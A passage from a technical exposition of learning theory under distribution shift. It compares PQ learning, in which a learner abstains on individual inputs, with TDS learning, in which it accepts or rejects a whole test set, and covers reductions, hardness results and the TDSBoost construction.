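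How well URejectron works in practice depends on the classifier and the attack. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) combined it with a deep network, and the combination worked against one method of making small changes to images but failed against another.

URejectron needs a stronger ERM routine than Rejectron. Each pair of classifiers c and c′ has a disagreement function, which equals 1 where they differ and 0 elsewhere. URejectron has to find the disagreement function that best separates the test inputs, labelled 1, from the training inputs, labelled 0. With halfspaces, this means searching over pairs of boundaries instead of single ones.

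URejectron also rejects some points whose labels the training data already determine. In the earlier threshold example, with P uniform on [0, 1], Q uniform on [2, 3] and the true cut-off at 1/2, one negative training example determines all the test labels, so Rejectron answers on every test point. URejectron does not use the training labels. The thresholds with cut-offs at 1.5 and 3.5 agree on every training input, since both are positive on all of [0, 1], but disagree on all of [2, 3]. URejectron therefore rejects every test point, even though the training labels rule out both thresholds.

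## The computational cost of rejecting points, and what label queries change

Rejectron and URejectron both depend on an ERM oracle, an exact ERM routine that the analysis assumes is fast. When some function in C fits every label, finding it can be easy. For halfspaces, linear programming does this in polynomial time. But usually no function in C fits all the artificial labels in Rejectron's searches, so the oracle must find the one that fits them best, which is the task that makes ERM NP-hard.

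Learning theorists call this noisy version of the problem agnostic learning. The labels may follow no rule at all, and the learner must output a classifier h with

error of h ≤ (lowest error of any function in C) + ε.

Kalai and Kanade note that an ERM oracle for a class C of finite VC dimension is equivalent to an agnostic learner that always outputs a function from C.

PQ learning may not be as hard as ERM, because a different algorithm might not need ERM. Kalai and Kanade proved that PQ learning is equivalent, up to polynomial factors in running time, to reliable learning, which seems to be harder than PAC learning but easier than agnostic learning.

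### Learning with almost no false positives

Kalai, Kanade and Mansour use spam filtering as their main example in *Reliable Agnostic Learning*. Hiding a legitimate message (a false positive) does more damage than letting spam through (a false negative), so the learner should produce almost no false positives and catch as much spam as it can within that limit.

Let false₊(h) be the probability that h answers positive when the label is negative, and false₋(h) the probability that it answers negative when the label is positive. Training and test inputs have the same distribution here, but the labels may be arbitrary. A positive reliable learner must output a classifier h with

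false₊(h) ≤ ε and false₋(h) ≤ opt₊ + ε,

where opt₊ is the lowest false₋ of any function in C that makes no false positives.

Suppose half of all mail is spam. The best rule in C that never flags a legitimate message catches 60% of the spam. The spam it misses is 20% of all mail, so opt₊ is 20%. Another rule catches 95% of the spam but flags 1% of legitimate messages, for a total error of 3%. An agnostic learner must get its error close to 3%, but a positive reliable learner only needs to get close to 20%, because it can ignore rules that flag legitimate messages.

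A negative reliable learner limits false negatives instead. Kalai and Kanade call a class reliably learnable if it has efficient learners of both kinds.

Kalai and colleagues showed that reliable learning is no harder than agnostic learning. Before running an agnostic learner, one flips each positive label to negative with probability 1/2 − ε/4. On the altered data, the error of any classifier g is

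false₊(g) + (ε/2) · false₋(g) + a constant that is the same for every g,

where both rates refer to the original labels. With ε = 10%, a false positive now costs 20 times as much as a false negative. An agnostic learner that comes within ε²/2 of the lowest error on this data is a positive reliable learner for the original data.

Reliable learning is also no easier than PAC learning. If the labels are noise-free, the labelling function makes no errors, so opt₊ is zero and both error rates of h are at most ε.

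### From reliable learning to PQ learning

Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, uses reliable learners to build a PQ learner. As described earlier, it splits the inputs by the label that a trained classifier h gives them. On the negative part, it repeats these steps:

1. Build a sample that consists in equal shares of training inputs and not yet rejected test inputs, all from the negative part. The training inputs keep their true labels, and every test input gets a positive label.
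2. Run the positive reliable learner on this sample to obtain a classifier g. If g labels less than a fraction ε/2 of the remaining test inputs positive, stop.
3. Otherwise, reject every input in this part that g labels positive. Stop if the remaining test inputs make up at most a fraction ε of Q.

If the negative part initially contains less than a fraction ε of P, the algorithm rejects that entire part. It handles the positive part the same way, using a negative reliable learner and reversing the labels.

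Few errors remain when the loop stops. The true labelling function f makes no false positives on the artificial sample, because the training inputs carry f's labels and all the test inputs are labelled positive. The reliable learner's output g must therefore label almost as many of the remaining test inputs positive as f does. In this part, the test inputs that f labels positive are h's mistakes. As long as these mistakes make up more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs, g yields enough inputs to reject and the loop continues.

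The algorithm rejects little of P because g has almost no false positives. It runs for at most M = (2/ε) · ln(1/ε) rounds, and in each round the rejected points on which h is correct make up at most a fraction ε/M of P, so the total rejection rate is at most ε plus the error of h under P. For ε = 10%, there are up to 46 rounds, and the reliable learner must be accurate to within about 0.1% in each.

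When h labels everything negative, as in the interval example with only negative training examples, each round of Slice-and-Dice runs the same search as Rejectron. But in general, Slice-and-Dice can use a weaker subroutine, because it needs to control only one kind of error in each part. Kalai and Kanade suggest that in practice, a standard classifier that gives negative examples a very large weight can replace the positive reliable learner.

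### From PQ learning to reliable learning

The reverse reduction seems difficult because PQ learning requires noise-free training labels, while reliable learning allows arbitrary ones. Suppose a company wants to train a positive reliable spam filter on a collection of labelled mail. It gives the PQ learner the legitimate messages as training examples, all labelled negative, and the spam messages as unlabelled test inputs.

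Let c* be the best rule in C that makes no false positives. This rule labels every legitimate message negative, so it fits all the training labels. The PQ guarantee therefore holds with c* as the labelling function, no matter how noisy the original labels were.

The company's filter labels a message positive if the PQ learner labels it positive or abstains, and negative otherwise. It flags few legitimate messages, because the PQ learner rejects few inputs from P and, if its test sample also includes inputs from P, mislabels few of them. A spam message gets through only if the PQ learner labels it negative. Either c* also labels it negative, which happens with probability opt₊, or the PQ learner accepts the message and disagrees with c*, which happens with probability at most ε.

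### Parities and conjunctions

A parity function labels an input positive if an odd number of the bits in a fixed set of positions are 1. When two inputs are added bit by bit, modulo 2, the label of the sum is the sum of their labels. So a learner that knows the labels of 110 and 011 can work out the label of 101, but not that of 100. Kalai and Kanade's PQ learner for parities answers on every input that is a sum of training inputs and rejects all others. It never errs, and it needs only Gaussian elimination, which takes polynomial time.

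It also rejects little of P. If an input is not a sum of training inputs, half of the parities that fit the sample label it positive and half negative. With enough training examples, every parity that fits the sample has error at most ε/2 under P. Such inputs therefore make up at most a fraction ε of P.

Noise makes parities much harder to learn. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for learning parities from noisy labels, and several cryptographic systems rely on the assumption that there is none. Kanade and Thaler (2014), in *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, found a similar difference for majority functions on n bits. Their reliable learner takes roughly 2^√n time, while every agnostic learner known at the time took time exponential in n.

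The case of conjunctions suggests that PQ learning is harder than PAC learning. A conjunction answers positive if every bit in a fixed set is 1. With noise-free labels and no shift, a learner can PAC learn a conjunction by starting with all the bits and deleting each one that is 0 in some positive example. But PQ learning conjunctions is at least as hard as PAC learning DNF formulas, which has been an open problem since Valiant introduced it in 1984. A DNF formula answers positive if at least one of several conjunctions, called its terms, does. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a filter that flags a message if it contains all the words "Nigeria", "bank", "transaction" and "million", or all the words in another such list.

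Suppose a formula with ten terms labels half of all inputs positive. Any input that satisfies a term satisfies the formula, so no term makes false positives. At least one term covers a tenth of the positive inputs. On data labelled by this formula, a positive reliable learner for conjunctions will therefore identify about a tenth of the positives with almost no false positives, which makes it correct on about 55% of inputs. Boosting can combine many classifiers that are slightly better than guessing into an accurate one.

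Negative reliable learning of conjunctions is easy because a learner can find a conjunction from positive examples alone. All the difficulty comes from positive reliable learning, so the hard step in Slice-and-Dice is finding test inputs that h labels negative but that might be positive.

The fastest known algorithm for learning DNF formulas of polynomial size takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) time, and *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) reports that nobody has improved on it in over two decades. Proofs that the problem is hard rest on conjectures. The newest proof, in Vardi's *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026), assumes that learning with errors (LWE) is hard, as does much of modern cryptography. The task in LWE is to distinguish linear equations with a hidden solution and small random errors from equations with random right-hand sides.

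Vardi starts from an encryption scheme based on LWE. Anyone can encrypt random bits with its public key, which produces examples with the ciphertexts as inputs and the original bits as labels. The labelling function is decryption with the secret key. Vardi rewrites the ciphertexts so that decryption becomes a DNF formula of polynomial size. An efficient learner for such formulas could then decrypt new messages without the key. The proof assumes that LWE in dimension n is hard even for algorithms that run in time about 2^(n^β), for some fixed β between 1/2 and 1. Earlier proofs used less widely studied assumptions, such as the hardness of refuting random logical formulas.

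### Halfspaces

For halfspaces, the corresponding problem is to learn an intersection of several halfspaces, the set of points that lie in all of them. A convex hexagon, for instance, is an intersection of six halfspaces in the plane.

Suppose all training inputs lie inside a hexagon and have positive labels, and all test inputs lie outside it. Each side of the hexagon defines a halfspace that contains the whole hexagon, and any of these six halfspaces could be the labelling function. To keep its error within ε whichever halfspace is correct, a PQ learner may label at most a fraction ε of the test inputs positive beyond any one side, or 6ε in total. It must also label almost everything inside the hexagon positive. A PQ learner for halfspaces therefore also learns the hexagon, which is approximately the region it labels positive.

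With k halfspaces the bound becomes kε, which is useful only if k is less than about 1/ε. Klivans and colleagues conclude that learning halfspaces to accuracy ε, with either kind of rejection, is at least as hard as PAC learning an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces.

Even an intersection of two halfspaces is hard to learn in high dimensions. If a point lies outside the intersection, its label does not show which halfspace excludes it. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gave the first PAC learner for two halfspaces that runs in less than exponential time in the dimension n. For k halfspaces, it runs in time about 2^(√n · (log n)^O(k)). It is not known whether two halfspaces can be learned in polynomial time.

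The difficulty remains even with a margin, which is a point's distance from the boundary relative to the scale of the data. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (Patel and Vempala, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns intersections of k halfspaces with margin ρ in time about 2^√(n · log k · log(1/ρ)). This nearly matches the known lower bounds, some of which depend on conjectures about lattice problems. Conjunctions are halfspaces in which every input has a margin of at least one over a polynomial in n, so the link to DNF formulas also applies to halfspaces with a margin.

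The reductions are theorems, but each conclusion about hardness also needs a conjecture:

| Conclusion | Proved | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| PQ learning is easier than agnostic learning | Parities have an efficient PQ learner | Parities with noisy labels have no efficient learner |
| PQ learning of conjunctions is hard | It would give an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas | DNF formulas have no efficient PAC learner |
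| PQ learning of halfspaces is hard | It would give an efficient PAC learner for intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces | Intersections of many halfspaces have no efficient PAC learner |

If P = NP, all three conjectures are false, because ERM would then take polynomial time for these classes. The conclusion for halfspaces also depends on the accuracy ε. At ε = 10%, the reduction yields intersections of only about ten halfspaces, but the lattice-based lower bounds apply only when the number of halfspaces grows with the dimension, so they do not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm in this case.

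### Querying the labels of chosen points

The PQ learners discussed so far cannot choose which inputs are labeled. Klivans and colleagues showed that halfspaces become tractable if the learner can also make membership queries, in which it picks any input and receives its label. The learner must make all its queries before it sees the test inputs, so it cannot ask for their labels. In the hexagon example, the learner would use queries outside the hexagon to find which of the six halfspaces is the true one. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the dimension n, 1/ε and log(1/δ) for every P and Q.

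Queries remove the difficulty for conjunctions. The learner changes one bit of the all-1s input to 0 and asks for the label, which is negative only if the conjunction contains that bit. After n queries, one for each bit, the learner knows the whole conjunction and has no reason to reject anything.

Halfspaces over real-valued inputs take more work, because the training inputs may lie extremely close to the boundary. The algorithm first adds a coordinate equal to 1 to every input. In the enlarged space, the boundary passes through the origin, and the label of x is the sign of w·x, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The length of x doesn't affect this sign, so the algorithm scales every input to length 1. The margin of x is then |w·x|.

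To estimate w, the learner draws random points from a Gaussian centred on the origin and queries their labels, which are +1 or −1. It multiplies each point by its label and takes the average. The multiplication moves every point to the positive side of the boundary. In directions parallel to the boundary the points cancel out, so their average lies in the direction of w. With the right variance, its expected value is w.

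With about n/γ² queries, ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner gets an estimate ŵ within γ/3 of w. For an input x of length 1, w·x and ŵ·x differ by at most γ/3. The learner answers only if |ŵ·x| is at least 2γ/3, and uses the sign of ŵ·x as the label. With γ = 0.3, for example, the two products differ by at most 0.1, and the learner answers if |ŵ·x| is at least 0.2. All its answers are correct, and it answers every input whose margin is at least 0.3.

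If P lies close to the boundary, this learner would reject nearly all of P. The algorithm therefore first applies a Forster transform, a linear map chosen so that the training inputs are spread evenly in all directions after they are rescaled to length 1. Suppose the training inputs in the plane are (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) and the boundary is the horizontal axis. Both margins are about 0.01. Stretching the vertical axis by a factor of 100 moves the inputs to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and after rescaling, their margins are about 0.71. The linear map turns a halfspace through the origin into another such halfspace, so the learner can estimate the new w in the same way. To query a point in the transformed space, it maps the point back to the original space and asks for the label there.

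In n dimensions, the transform ensures that the average of (w·x)² over the training inputs is at least 1/(2n) for every w. At least a fraction 1/(4n) of the inputs then have a margin of 1/(2√n) or more. If too many inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, such as a single line through the origin, a suitable transform may not exist. In that case, the algorithm finds a subspace that contains a large share of the inputs and works inside it.

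The learner sets aside the training inputs on which it can now answer and repeats the procedure on the rest with a new transform and new queries. Each round removes at least a fraction 1/(4n) of the remaining inputs, so after 4n · ln(2/ε) rounds at most a fraction ε/2 of the sample is left. To classify a new input, the learner applies the transforms in order and uses the label from the first round in which the margin is large enough. If no round has a large enough margin, it abstains.

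The running time is polynomial, but the constants are large. For n = 10, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the algorithm as written makes about 9.5 million queries per round, for up to 120 rounds.

The learner never uses the test inputs, and with high probability its classifier is correct on every input it accepts. It therefore meets Rivest and Sloan's stricter reliability requirement.

This may seem to contradict an earlier lower bound for error-free learners of halfspaces. In *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019) studied inputs that are uniform in the d-dimensional unit ball. They proved that if the learner may query only points inside the ball, the number of queries must grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−1)/2), where ε is the rejection rate. For d = 10 and ε = 1%, this expression is a billion.

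The difficulty arises near the surface of the ball, where a hyperplane can cut off a thin cap. In high dimensions, a ball can contain an enormous number of non-overlapping caps. If every query so far has returned the same label, the boundary could still cut off any cap that the learner has not queried. An error-free learner must therefore query nearly all the caps or reject them.

Klivans and colleagues avoid this bound by allowing queries anywhere in space. Very far from the ball, about half of all points lie on each side of a hyperplane, even one that cuts off only a tiny cap of the ball. To find the label of a point (x, c) in the enlarged space, where c is the extra coordinate, the algorithm queries x/c and reverses the label if c is negative, so the query is far from the origin when c is close to zero.

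The bound of Hopkins and colleagues applies only to learners that never err. It does not rule out an efficient PQ learner that queries only inside the ball, since a PQ learner may make a few errors and can use the test inputs. Restricting queries to the ball would matter in practice because someone has to label the queried points. A radiologist can label a real scan but can't meaningfully label a random array of pixel values.

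## Rejecting a whole test set: what TDS learning guarantees

A TDS learner receives the same data as a PQ learner but accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. It outputs a classifier h that labels every input if it accepts, and nothing if it rejects. Klivans and colleagues designed the framework to avoid the ERM oracles and reliable learners that general PQ learners relied on at the time.

### The two conditions

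With noise-free labels, the definition sets two conditions. Each must hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, h has error at most ε under Q.
- Completeness: if Q = P, the learner accepts.

Soundness applies to every Q. Completeness rules out a learner that always rejects. When Q = P, the two conditions together amount to ordinary PAC learning.

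When Q differs from P, a TDS learner may always reject, even if the shift is harmless. In the earlier example, with P uniform on [−1, 1] and Q uniform on [0, 1], it may reject every sample from Q even though the error under Q is at most twice the error under P. Rejection is evidence that the distribution has shifted, because the learner rejects with probability at most δ when Q equals P, but it is not evidence that h would have done badly. The learner may also accept a Q that is very far from P, provided h is accurate there, so acceptance is evidence that h is accurate but not that Q equals P.

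Some TDS learners guarantee more than the definition requires. For example, Klivans and colleagues describe a learner for halfspaces through the origin that accepts every isotropic log-concave test distribution. These distributions have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and they include the standard Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a suitably scaled ball.

The probability δ is taken over all runs of the learner, including those that end in rejection. Suppose δ is 5% and, for some Q, the learner accepts 4% of samples, each time with a bad classifier. This satisfies the definition, but a user who keeps drawing new samples from Q until one is accepted will end up with a bad classifier.

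With noise-free labels and unlimited computing time, the classical bound from domain adaptation gives a TDS learner. The learner runs ERM, estimates the discrepancy between P and Q from unlabelled samples, and accepts only if the estimate is small. If Q = P, the discrepancy is zero and the learner accepts. As before, the obstacle is the time needed to compute the discrepancy.

Certifying a classifier can require far more examples than learning it. In ordinary learning, a user can check h on fresh labelled examples, but a TDS learner has no test labels. Klivans and colleagues proved that this gap exists for monotone functions on d bits, in which switching a bit on never turns a positive label negative. When P is uniform, agnostic learners for this class run in time of roughly 2^√d for constant ε. Any TDS learner with ε and δ of at most 0.1 needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples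 when d is large, even with noise-free labels.

Noisy labels call for a weaker soundness condition. The standard form allows a test error of λ + opt + ε, where opt is the smallest training error of any function in C. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that without shift λ equals 2·opt, so this bound becomes 3·opt + ε, while an agnostic learner reaches opt + ε. Stavropoulos keeps completeness but proposes a stricter soundness condition, which requires that for every function f in C, the fraction of Q on which h and f disagree is at most the training error of f plus ε. Adding the test error of f to both sides shows that h then has test error at most λ + ε.

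### One region for both kinds of refusal

Let P be the standard Gaussian in the plane and C the class of halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. A unit vector w perpendicular to the boundary determines the labels. The learner computes an estimate ŵ of w from noise-free training data. With 2,000 examples, the angle between ŵ and w is below β = 0.01 radians (about half a degree) with probability above 99%.

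The true boundary is then a line within an angle β of the estimated one. This determines the label of every point except those within an angle β of the estimated boundary. These points form a double wedge that takes up an angle of 4β out of the full 2π. Since the Gaussian is the same in every direction, the wedge has probability 4β/2π = 2β/π under P, or 0.64%.

A PQ learner can abstain inside the wedge and answer everywhere else. Its rejection rate is 0.64%, and it makes no errors under any Q. Goel and colleagues note that this selector does not depend on the test inputs.

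A TDS learner counts the test points in the wedge and rejects the set if there are too many. For ε = 2%, the algorithm of Klivans and colleagues sets the limit at 3ε/4, or 1.5% of the test points. All of h's errors lie in the wedge, so h mislabels at most 1.5% of an accepted test set. The remaining 0.5% allows for the difference between the test sample and Q.

Three test sets of 10,000 points show how the two learners differ:

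| Test set | Points in the wedge | PQ learner | TDS learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from P | About 64 | Answers about 9,936 points | Accepts and answers all points |
| All points within 30° of ŵ | 0 | Answers all points | Accepts and answers all points |
| 10% of points in the wedge | 1,000 | Answers 9,000 points | Rejects the set |

On the first test set, the TDS learner also labels the 64 doubtful points. It gets at most half of them wrong on average, because the true boundary lies on only one side of the estimated one. Of the three test sets, this is the only one the definition requires the learner to accept.

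The second test set has shifted a lot from P. Only a sixth of P lies within 30° of ŵ, so the total variation distance is at least 5/6. But the test points are far from the boundary, and h labels all of them correctly.

When the TDS learner rejects the third set, it also rejects 9,000 points whose labels are not in doubt. It might even have labelled the whole set correctly, if all 1,000 doubtful points lay on the side of the estimated boundary away from the true one. It cannot check this without test labels.

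In higher dimensions, the learner needs a more precise estimate, because the wedge's share of P grows with √d. In 100 dimensions, an angle of 0.01 leaves about 8% of P in doubt, and getting back to 0.64% requires an angle of about 0.0008. Klivans and colleagues use on the order of (d/ε)^(3/2) training examples, compared with d/ε for learning without shift. For d = 100 and ε = 1%, that is a million examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

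### Comparing moments

The wedge method works only if the training data locate the boundary, which they may not do if the halfspace need not pass through the origin. Suppose P is the standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions and the boundary is at distance 10 from the origin. Almost certainly, no training example falls beyond the boundary, so all the labels are negative and the learner cannot tell which direction the boundary is in. Every input more than 10 from the origin is then doubtful, because it lies beyond some boundary at that distance. Nearly half of P's probability mass is that far out, so a learner that counted doubtful points would reject even when Q = P.

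For such cases, Klivans and colleagues compare moments. A moment of degree k is the average of a product of k coordinates, with repeats allowed. For example, the average of x₁²x₃x₇ is a moment of degree 4. The learner computes all moments of the test inputs up to a chosen degree and rejects if any of them differs noticeably from the same moment of P.

Fourth moments are enough for the boundary at distance 10. Let v be the unknown unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The quantity (v·x)⁴ is a weighted sum of products of four coordinates, and its average under P is 3 for every v. If the test set's moments match those of P closely enough, its average over the test set is also about 3. Each test point beyond the boundary has (v·x)⁴ ≥ 10,000, so such points make up at most about 0.03% of the test set, and a classifier that always answers negative errs on at most that fraction. The learner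 doesn't need to find v, but it must compare the averages of about 4.4 million products of four coordinates.

Boundaries closer to the origin require higher moments, up to a degree proportional to log(1/ε). If the training sample contains enough examples of both labels, the learner can instead estimate the boundary and count doubtful points as before. The combined algorithm runs in time d^O(log(1/ε)).

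A more general version of the moment test also covers decision trees and intersections of halfspaces. The learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels, written as +1 and −1, and uses its sign as the classifier. It accepts a test set only if all moments up to degree 2k match those of P. The squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its average over an accepted test set is nearly the same as under P. Polynomials that are close under P are therefore also close on the test set. The labelling function is usually not a polynomial of low degree, so the proof also requires two low-degree polynomials that bound it tightly from above and below.

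This approach depends on a well-behaved P, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on bit strings. Klivans and colleagues (2026) show that, under the hardness conjectures described earlier, even halfspaces cannot be TDS learned efficiently without some assumption of this kind.

Goel and colleagues report that before their 2024 work, every known PQ learner for general halfspaces took time exponential in some power of d, even for Gaussian P. The moment test did not help, because a mismatch in an average does not show which points cause it. Nobody knew an efficient way to make the moments match by removing test points, and doing so could discard a constant fraction of the good ones.

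Sometimes no acceptable selector can make the averages match. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the example of P uniform on [−1, 1] and Q uniform on [0, 1]. A selector that rejects little of P must keep almost all of [0, 1], so nearly all the test points it keeps are above 0, compared with half of P. A PQ learner must still answer on these points, whereas a TDS learner can reject the whole set. The option to reject the set makes the problem easier, but the moment test can reject over a very small shift.

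### Lowering the failure probability

Klivans and colleagues prove some of their results only for a fixed failure probability, such as 1%. In ordinary learning, a user can reduce the failure probability by running the learner several times and keeping the classifier with the fewest errors on fresh labelled examples. A TDS learner has no test labels for comparing its classifiers, so they use a majority vote instead.

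To make failure less likely, the user can run the learner T times, each time on new samples from P and Q, and reject the test set if most runs reject. Otherwise, the user takes the first T/2 classifiers from accepting runs and gives each input the label that most of them predict. If a single run fails with probability at most 10%, a number of runs proportional to log(1/(εδ)) reduces the failure probability to δ. The error bound rises from ε to 4ε, so the user has to run the original learner with ε/4 to keep the bound at ε.

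The factor of 4 comes from inputs on which many classifiers make the same mistake. Call a run good if its classifier has error at most ε, and call an input hard if a good run mislabels it with probability above 1/3. Hard inputs therefore make up at most a fraction 3ε of Q. On any other input, a single vote is correct with probability at least 9/10 · 2/3 = 3/5, so with enough votes the majority is almost always right. Its mistakes on these inputs add at most another ε.

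If every run accepts, and ε and δ are both 1%, this argument requires about 460 votes and therefore 920 runs. Reducing δ to 0.01% adds only another 460 runs, but each run needs its own samples.

The vote also protects users who would otherwise resubmit samples until one passes, because a distribution that passes in only 4% of runs has almost no chance of passing in half of them.

### When one verdict is enough

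A single verdict suits decisions that concern the whole test set. Klivans and colleagues cite studies in which models for detecting diseases such as skin cancer and pneumonia generalized poorly, often because of distribution shift. A hospital considering such a model can run a TDS learner on its own unlabelled scans. If the learner accepts, the hospital knows, without labelling any of them, that the overall error rate is low.

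TDS learning also suits users who need totals. Suppose the hospital wants to know what share of last month's scans show an abnormality. If a TDS learner accepts the scans with ε = 2%, its estimate is off by at most two percentage points. A PQ learner that abstains on 10% of the scans leaves the share uncertain by up to ten points, and the hospital can't extrapolate from the other 90% because the rejected scans are not a random sample.

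When each answer is useful by itself, rejecting the whole set can discard many good answers, as with the 9,000 points in the third test set above. It also lets an adversary easily shut the system down. A test set of 10,000 points from P has about 64 points in the wedge, and the limit is 150. If an adversary moves about 90 more points into the wedge, the TDS learner rejects everything, while a PQ learner would only abstain on those 90 in addition to the 64.

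A user can limit the waste by dividing the test set. If the scans come from ten hospitals and only one is unfamiliar, running the learner on each hospital's scans separately can keep the other nine hospitals' scans from being rejected. But each group must be large enough for the test, and the user has to know in advance how to divide the set.

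## Converting one kind of rejection into the other

In 2026, Klivans and colleagues proved that an algorithm can find a useful division of the test set by running a TDS learner many times. Their construction turns every distribution-free TDS learner into a PQ learner. The opposite conversion, which Klivans and colleagues published in 2024, is much simpler.

### From single points to the whole set

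A user can turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner with error at most ε. The user first runs the PQ learner with selective error and rejection rate each limited to ε/4, which gives a classifier h and a set S of accepted inputs. The user then draws fresh test points and rejects the whole test set if more than a fraction ε/3 of them lie outside S. Otherwise, the user ignores S and labels every input with h.

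Soundness holds because each input that h mislabels lies either outside S or inside it, so

error of h under Q ≤ rej_Q + err_Q.

If the test set passes, at most a fraction ε/3 of the fresh points lie outside S. With enough fresh points, rej_Q is then at most 2ε/3 with high probability. By the PQ guarantee, err_Q is at most ε/4, so rej_Q + err_Q is less than ε.

To prove completeness, suppose Q = P. Then rej_Q = rej_P ≤ ε/4. This is below the limit of ε/3, so with enough fresh points the test set passes with high probability.

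For ε = 6%, the user runs the PQ learner at 1.5% and accepts if at most 2% of the fresh points lie outside S. The true rejection rate under Q is then at most 4%, and h has error at most 5.5%. The user needs a number of fresh points proportional to log(1/δ)/ε². They have to be fresh because the PQ learner chose S after seeing the first batch, so the share of that batch outside S may not reflect the true rejection rate.

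Because this conversion gives the PQ learner samples from the original P and Q, it also works for a fixed P. For example, a PQ learner for Gaussian training inputs becomes a TDS learner for Gaussian training inputs. The PQ learner for halfspaces that uses membership queries becomes a TDS learner that also uses them.

Lower bounds carry over in the opposite direction, from TDS learning to PQ learning. TDS learners for monotone functions on d bits need at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples when P is uniform and d is large. Klivans and colleagues prove the same bound for convex sets under a Gaussian P. PQ learners for these classes therefore also need exponentially many examples, at least when both of their limits are 2.5% or lower.

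The proof for monotone functions compares two situations:

- Q equals P and the true function is negative everywhere. The learner must accept and answer negative on most inputs.
- Q is uniform over a random list of 2^(0.1d) bit strings. The true function is positive on every string in the list, and on every string that results from switching on more bits in one of them. The learner must reject or answer positive on most test inputs.

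With only 2^(0.04d) examples of each kind, a listed string almost never appears twice, so the test sample looks like a sample from P. The training sample almost never contains a positive example either, because a random string has all the 1s of a given random string with probability (3/4)^d. The learner therefore can't tell the two situations apart and must fail in at least one of them.

### Splitting the inputs into regions

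The reverse conversion seems much harder, because a TDS learner that rejects a test set does not identify which inputs caused the rejection. But the learner might still accept part of a set that it rejects as a whole.

Let P again be uniform on [−1, 1] and Q uniform on [0, 1]. A TDS learner may reject every sample from Q. Suppose we split the line at 0. No test inputs fall to the left, so any label works there. To the right, training and test inputs are both uniform on [0, 1]. If the user runs the TDS learner on this part alone, completeness requires it to accept, and soundness guarantees an accurate classifier. The combined learner answers every test input, even if the original learner rejects them all.

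If Q also produced inputs above 1, where P has no mass, they would form another region, and the selector would abstain there.

TDSBoost, the algorithm of Klivans and colleagues, looks for such a partition for arbitrary P and Q. It can run the TDS learner inside a region because the labelling function f is still in C and the learner is distribution-free, meaning that its guarantee holds for every training distribution, including P restricted to that region. TDSBoost must find the regions using only this learner, which accepts or rejects whole samples.

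### From a verdict on m points to a verdict on one

Suppose the TDS learner uses m test points and fails with probability at most 1%. TDSBoost treats the learner as rejecting if it rejects samples of m points from Q at least 2% of the time. By completeness, the learner rejects samples from P at most 1% of the time. In that case, its probability of accepting is at least one percentage point higher for samples from P than for samples from Q, so it can distinguish the two distributions, but it needs m points to do so.

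TDSBoost first chooses a training set and keeps it fixed. The gap of one percentage point is an average over training sets, so some training sets must have a gap of at least half a point. TDSBoost draws training sets until it finds one with an estimated gap of at least 0.4 points, which ensures a true gap of at least 0.3 points.

If we replace m test points from P one at a time with points from Q, the acceptance probability falls by at least 0.003 in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.003/m or more. The samples before and after that replacement differ only in whether one point comes from P or Q. Theorists call this a hybrid argument because the intermediate samples mix points from P and Q.

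This gives a way to test a single input x. TDSBoost puts x in the place of the critical point, fills the other m − 1 places with stored points from P and Q, and runs the TDS learner. It counts a vote for P if the learner accepts and a vote for Q if it rejects. The probability of a vote for P is higher when x comes from P than when it comes from Q, by an amount of order 1/m. The critical place isn't known in advance, so TDSBoost tries all m places with many different fillings and measures how well each combination works.

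The earlier halfspace learner, which counts doubtful points, shows how a decision about a set can become a decision about a point. It accepts 10,000 test points if at most 150 of them lie in the wedge around the estimated boundary. Suppose the wedge contains 0.64% of P and 10% of Q. A sample from P has about 64 points in the wedge, and replacing about 920 of the sample's points with points from Q raises the count to about 150. About 3% of fillings then put exactly 150 of the other 9,999 points in the wedge. In those fillings, the learner rejects if x lies in the wedge and accepts if it does not. The PQ learner in that example used this rule as its selector.

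Here an input from P gets a vote for P with probability 99.4%, compared with 90% for an input from Q. For an arbitrary TDS learner, the hybrid argument guarantees only a difference of order 1/m.

### Why ordinary boosting gets stuck

When m is large, a test with an advantage of 1/m is barely better than random guessing, so boosting is the natural remedy. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, trains classifiers one after another, giving more weight to the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong.

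The examples here are inputs from P and Q, and the task is to tell which distribution each came from. A round of AdaBoost reweights them, producing two new distributions, P′ and Q′. If the TDS learner rejects samples from these, the hybrid argument gives another weak test and boosting can continue.

If the learner accepts, it returns a classifier with low error under Q′, but that classifier may have high error under Q. For instance, a group of inputs might make up half of Q and 1% of Q′. A classifier that mislabels exactly that group has 1% error under Q′ but 50% under Q. AdaBoost cannot continue either, because it has no test that distinguishes P′ from Q′.

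### The branching program

TDSBoost therefore sorts inputs into regions instead of reweighting them. It adapts a method from *Martingale Boosting* (Long and Servedio, 2005) that arranges weak classifiers in a branching program, a network of nodes in levels with a single node at the top. Each input starts at the top node and moves down one level at a time. Each node has a weak test built for the inputs that reach it. If the test votes for P, the input goes to the right, and if it votes for Q, the input goes to the left.

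Inputs on the same level that have received the same number of votes for P are at the same node, regardless of the order of the votes, so level t has only t nodes. In a decision tree, paths never rejoin, so the number of nodes could double at every level.

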